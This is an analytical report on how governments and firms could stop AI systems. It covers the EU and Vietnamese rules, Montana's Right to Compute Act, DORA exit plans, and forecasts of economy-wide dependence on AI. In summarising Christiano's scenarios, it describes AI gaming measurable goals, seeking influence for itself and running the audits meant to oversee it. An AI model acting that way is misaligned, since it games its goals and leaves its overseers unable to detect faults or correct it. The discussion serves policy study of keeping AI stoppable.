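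There was a good case for some exemption, because without one every operator of an older high-risk system would have had to redesign it, replace it or switch it off by the same date, when the standards for a compliant replacement might not yet exist. Companies also update AI products often, so many exemptions may lapse within a few years. But the exemption has no end date for private companies, whereas public authorities, and the providers of systems intended for them, must comply by 2 August 2030. Vietnam's rules are stricter. Existing systems there have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, and the authorities can suspend a system during that period if they find that it poses a risk of serious harm.

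### Rights to compute and claims for compensation

Some American legislators have restricted the government's power to interfere with computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, requires government limits on the lawful private use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That wording comes from the strictest test American courts apply to laws that restrict constitutional rights. The Act defines computing resources broadly enough to include AI software.

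Under this test, a Montana agency would need strong evidence of harm to halt an AI system, and would have to show that no narrower measure would work. It could probably defend an order against one system with a demonstrated fault. A precautionary order based on a 25 percent chance of a fault in an opaque model would be much harder to defend, even if the possible harm far exceeded the cost of stopping. In practice, the Act raises the probability *p* that the state must prove, regardless of the size of the harm *H*.

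Montana's Act binds state and local government, so it would not have affected the federal order on Fable 5, and it does not stop a provider from withdrawing its own product. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could override it for a particular kind of AI. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, which would be much harder to undo. No court is known to have applied Montana's Act to an order stopping an AI system. The Act also requires deployers to adopt a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but they can comply without having another way to run the infrastructure.

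The need to pay compensation may also make it harder for a government to stop an AI system. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. A company would have a strong claim to payment if officials seized its servers, but courts usually treat an order to stop using a model as regulation, which rarely requires payment. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court said that owners of commercial goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

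Customers have even weaker claims. In October 1917 the US government requisitioned all the steel plate that one company would produce in 1918, and a buyer called Omnia lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing. A business that lost access to a model through a lawful federal order would probably be in the same position. It would then have a strong reason to fight the order before it took effect, because it would not be compensated afterwards.

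Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations shows how a promise can make a later stop more expensive. In 2010 the government extended the working lives of its reactors, but after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it reversed the extension and ordered an earlier phase-out. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016 but found that the companies deserved compensation for some lost output and money they had invested in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. An AI company could make a similar claim if a government exempted its system from new rules and then ordered it off the market. Article 111 contains no promise that the exemption will last, which would weaken the claim.

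### Keeping a stop affordable

A legal power to stop an AI system is of little use if stopping it would close a bank or hospital. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for computer services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming the service to its customers. It must write down its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service to another supplier or take it back in-house.

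The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals fairly well with vendor lock-in for a bank that uses an AI model to detect fraud. It does much less about the bank's dependence on AI itself, because the bank can name a rival's model as its alternative, even one that may share the same fault. Its testing requirement helps only if the bank tests doing the work without any model, which DORA does not specifically require.

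DORA can also make a sudden withdrawal harder. Contracts for these functions must provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves. This protects a bank from a supplier that wants to leave, but a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in its model might have to choose between breaking its contract and continuing to supply the model. As a last resort, supervisors can order a bank to suspend its use of a supplier designated as critical. They must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the bank's operations, so poor preparation by the bank gives them a legal reason not to act.

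Perez proposes extending preparation beyond finance, so that everyone who controls part of an AI system would have to maintain the capacity to stop it and use that capacity when a competent authority orders it. For an agent, this might involve the company that runs the model, the deployer whose tools the agent uses and the cloud company that hosts its program. They would need to agree on a plan before deployment. He notes that the EU already requires some of these companies to agree in writing on the help they owe one another in showing that a system complies with the Act. The agreement need not cover stopping the system.

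He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is off, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. American continuity rules for health records, electricity and banking require emergency plans and recovery procedures, but none requires an organisation to be able to work without AI.

Perez does not estimate what these duties would cost, but the insurer from the first worked example gives some idea. Stopping its model costs 20 million without claims staff and 11 million with enough of them to limit the disruption. If the insurer bears all 48 million of the harm and a fault is certain, it will stop either way, and the staff save it 9 million. If keeping the staff costs 1.5 million a year, they are worthwhile when such a fault occurs more than once every six years. If the insurer bears only a tenth of the harm,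 or 4.8 million, it won't stop even with the staff in place, so it will dismiss them. A legal duty is therefore most useful where harm falls on outsiders, because the operator then has no financial reason to keep a fallback. The duty also needs a regulator willing to order the stop, since this insurer would not stop even with a fallback.

Work remains after an AI system is turned off. Frimpong describes a risk-scoring algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. By 2021, after the scandal had brought down the government, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. He proposes a checklist for retiring a system that would require an organisation to preserve the record of its decisions, review what went wrong, repair the harm and name someone responsible for the remaining work.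 He expects organisations to follow it only if regulators or public purchasers insist, because the evidence it preserves could be used against them.

Making stops cheaper also makes unnecessary ones more likely. With its old staff still in place, the insurer had reason to stop at a little over a 1 percent chance of a fault, so nearly all its stops at that threshold would be false alarms. That is sensible as long as 0.6 million is the full cost of each stop, but the figure leaves out the harm to policyholders whose claims are delayed. Delays would hurt patients or benefit claimants more. Outsiders therefore bear some of the harm from stopping as well as from carrying on.

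Italy's ban on ChatGPT gave economists a rare chance to measure the harm from stopping an AI system. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on the software platform GitHub in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as more people used tools that disguised their location. The loss was brief because the block was easy to evade, so the order also gave less protection than it appeared to. A ban that nobody could evade might have reduced output much more.

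Perez wants emergency orders to state their reasons, name the specific activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. He also wants affected companies to get a prompt review. These limits would reduce the damage from a mistaken order, but each one also gives an operator a chance to delay a justified one. Perez warns that attackers could target the stop mechanism itself. Someone who imitated an official command could shut down a hospital's system, so the command needs authentication that works independently of the AI.

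Perez suggests delaying the final effect of some actions. A bank could wait before settling a large transfer ordered by an AI agent, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. Staff could then cancel a harmful action without switching off the whole system, and would have less reason to shut everything down at the first sign of a problem. The delay would also slow every legitimate transfer, so he would require it only where the possible harm is large enough and waiting is not dangerous.

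## Dependence across a whole economy

Perez's proposal assumes that a hospital or bank could still find people to run a minimum service while its AI was off. Several researchers predict that whole economies will lose this ability. No country has reached that point, so this case, unlike Horizon or Robodebt, is a forecast. The evidence for the steps in the forecast ranges from good to very weak.

### The scenarios

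Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, set out an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and to serve people's real goals, such as preventing crime, much less well. A police force run this way could improve its figures by suppressing complaints. People would correct such problems for a while, but eventually the corrections would themselves need AI. A country that put on the brakes would fall behind the others economically and militarily. Christiano also described a sudden ending, in which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes many automated systems fail together and people can no longer recover without them. (That ending also involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which the dependence does not require.)

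In his second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People no longer understand the designs, so they judge them by results, such as whether the shares pay and the products sell. For a time they "could shut the whole thing down" and let the new factories stand idle while experts worked out what they were doing. No country does, because it would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals stopped too. Life is also improving, with new homes and better products. Later, AI systems build and run the sensors and audits that should reveal trouble, and people have no independent way to discover a fault. Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. The story has harder alignment, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, and he put it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

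In that middle period, the cost of stopping depends on what others do. Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy-wide fault would cost each of two rival countries 40 percent of a year's output. If both stop, each loses 6 percent. A country that stops alone loses another 12 percent by falling behind, or 18 percent in total. Under the stopping condition, the two should stop together if the fault is more than 15 percent likely, but neither should stop alone unless it is more than 45 percent likely. If both put the chance at 25 percent, they carry on, although both would be better off if they stopped together.

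Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why institutions might stop serving people even if no system breaks down. Companies and governments have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that influence, and the effects reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying. AI-made media can make further delegation to AI seem normal. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to protect its citizens' influence and less freedom to restrain the companies.

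In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how the speed of AI could make an economy depend on it. AI first writes emails, then runs projects, departments and supply chains. Once business moves at AI's pace, human checks slow a company down, and it needs still more AI to keep up. They compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost.

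Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, argue that lock-in has already begun for individuals, societies and nations. They worry most about what happens when a service fails or a conflict cuts a country off from it. They develop their argument through detailed scenarios, so the claim that lock-in has begun needs support from other sources.

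Together these accounts describe four steps. Organisations delegate work to AI, competition pushes others to follow, people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and institutions come to rely on the money and speed that AI brings.

### Code that engineers no longer write

Delegation is easiest to document in software. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits before the company launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By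 January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, no longer made even small edits by hand, Fortune (2026) reported.

These figures need some care. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or disclose how much code ships without human changes, and that the figures are advertising for a tool that Anthropic sells. Amodei made a similar 90 percent claim in 2025, but it was not yet true then, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The Decoder gives only an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, so the later figure of 45 may partly reflect a different way of counting. Use of coding agents is also growing outside Anthropic. By the company's count, agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub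 projects as in late 2025.

Even with these reservations, engineers probably cannot read all the code they are responsible for. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. Reading those carefully, at 400 lines an hour, would take more than eleven hours. Anthropic therefore also has Claude check proposed changes, and the company estimated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic now relies on AI both to write its code and to review it.

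Delegating work to AI does not by itself create lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. Tasks done by code are also easier to take back than tasks that depend on an opaque model's judgement, because engineers can read the code, though there may be far too much of it to learn quickly.

### Competition

The pressure to delegate is clearest at AI companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build AI. Yet according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote in an amended version that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive models without significant human oversight or understanding. If both statements are true, a rival that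 let AI build its models this way despite the risk would gain an advantage over Anthropic.

There is less evidence for the rest of the economy. Adoption figures measure how many firms use AI, but not whether firms without it lose customers. Competitive pressure to use AI may still arrive before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working without AI will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, a person will still hold the job, but the work may reflect that person's values less than it used to.

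### Whether the skills survive

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the people who monitored automated systems had once done the work by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her point to computer security, where a specialist who relies on AI agents may not be able to step in when an agent misreads the situation. According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), operators who only supervise also lose track of what is happening, so they miss the signs that something has gone wrong.

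In an experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Because the participants were learning something new in a short session, the result is better evidence about how future engineers will learn than about whether experienced ones forget. The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates suggests that experienced workers may lose skills, but it comes from a single study.

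Lost skills matter more when many organisations need them at once. An insurer that dismissed its claims staff can still stop using a faulty model if it can hire clerks elsewhere. Suppose it needs 200 clerks and the country has 1,000 who can still do the job. If ten such insurers share the fault and stop together, they need 2,000 clerks, and half the work goes undone. Each insurer's exit plan may have been sensible on its own, but all of them relied on the same 1,000 clerks. This is the danger in Christiano's sudden ending, and an organisation won't discover it by testing only its own fallback.

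### Who relies on the money

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state applies much more to the future than to the present. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government drew about 84 percent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes and only about 11 percent from taxes on company profits, so it still needs its citizens to work.

AI companies and their suppliers already have a financial stake in the continued use of AI. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic and the companies that build its data centres need customers to buy far more AI than they do now. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines workers, service firms and infrastructure suppliers joining AI entrepreneurs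 in an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the system. Such a bloc could oppose a stop long before the whole economy depended on AI.

The clearest example of an institution that relied on AI's speed is the Pentagon, which kept using Claude during a war after calling its maker a security risk.

### Few providers and shared failures

Much of this work depends on a few companies. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Under American merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated when the squares of the companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. By Menlo's estimates, the total for these three companies alone is 2,770.

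If a provider with 40 percent of the market withdrew its models, the others would have to handle about two thirds more work, and they might not have enough computing power to do it.

Providers can also fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for about three hours. A business that used each as a backup for the other could have lost access to both. On 10 June that year, a routine update had disconnected many of OpenAI's servers and disrupted ChatGPT for much of the day, but rival services kept running.

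Public accounts of these outages mainly cover causes and repair times, so they offer little evidence of how much work people lost. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, found that trading in American shares fell during earlier ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Some investors apparently waited instead of reading the news themselves. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted much longer, but customers could move to an older model, so it did not show how they would manage without AI.

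None of these interruptions was nearly as severe as the collapse in the forecasts. They lasted hours or left a substitute running, and most of the people affected had learned their jobs before they had AI. An outage of the same length could do more damage in fifteen years, when many workers may never have done their jobs without AI.

### What the objections answer

Rival models reduce lock-in to any one vendor by making its model replaceable, as the Pentagon's change of suppliers showed, but they don't reduce lock-in to AI itself. Competition may even increase dependence on AI, since a firm has less reason to keep its clerks when it can choose between several cheap models.

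People cannot do without electricity, and few regret that. By the strict definition they are not locked in, because they would choose it again. The same is true of people in the prosperous middle period of Christiano's 2021 story. Dependence on AI could be equally harmless if the systems work well.

The comparison with electricity is less reassuring if the AI systems have a serious fault. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and engineers restored most of it within a day. They understood the grid, had power stations that could start without outside electricity, and could draw power from France and Morocco. An economy with a fault in its AI would need something similar, such as people or simple software able to restart essential work without AI. People also notice a power cut within seconds, whereas a model can wrongly refuse insurance claims for years before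 anyone notices.

Jedlička objects on political grounds that the gradual scenarios treat society as passive and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers broke machines in protest in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won a rule that studios could not require them to use it. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

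This objection counts against lock-in to AI itself, since a legislature could require employers to keep enough trained people to do the work. It is strongest while employers still need the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less to fear from workers and soldiers as they need fewer of them, and Jedlička himself accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. National differences help only if the countries that keep human staff can bear the cost. Christiano expected such countries to fall behind, but nobody has tested that.

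Lock-in is also easy to overstate, as Liebowitz and Margolis argued about the QWERTY keyboard. Many organisations that use AI today could still work without it, and some of the people who call AI unstoppable profit from it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen, and the paper concludes that this belief led him to expect no legislation to slow AI.

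The doubt applies to both kinds of lock-in and is a good reason not to treat the forecast as settled. But an exaggerated claim can become true partly because people believe it. A government that believes it is already too late to keep a fallback will not pay for one, and after enough years without trained staff, it will be too late.
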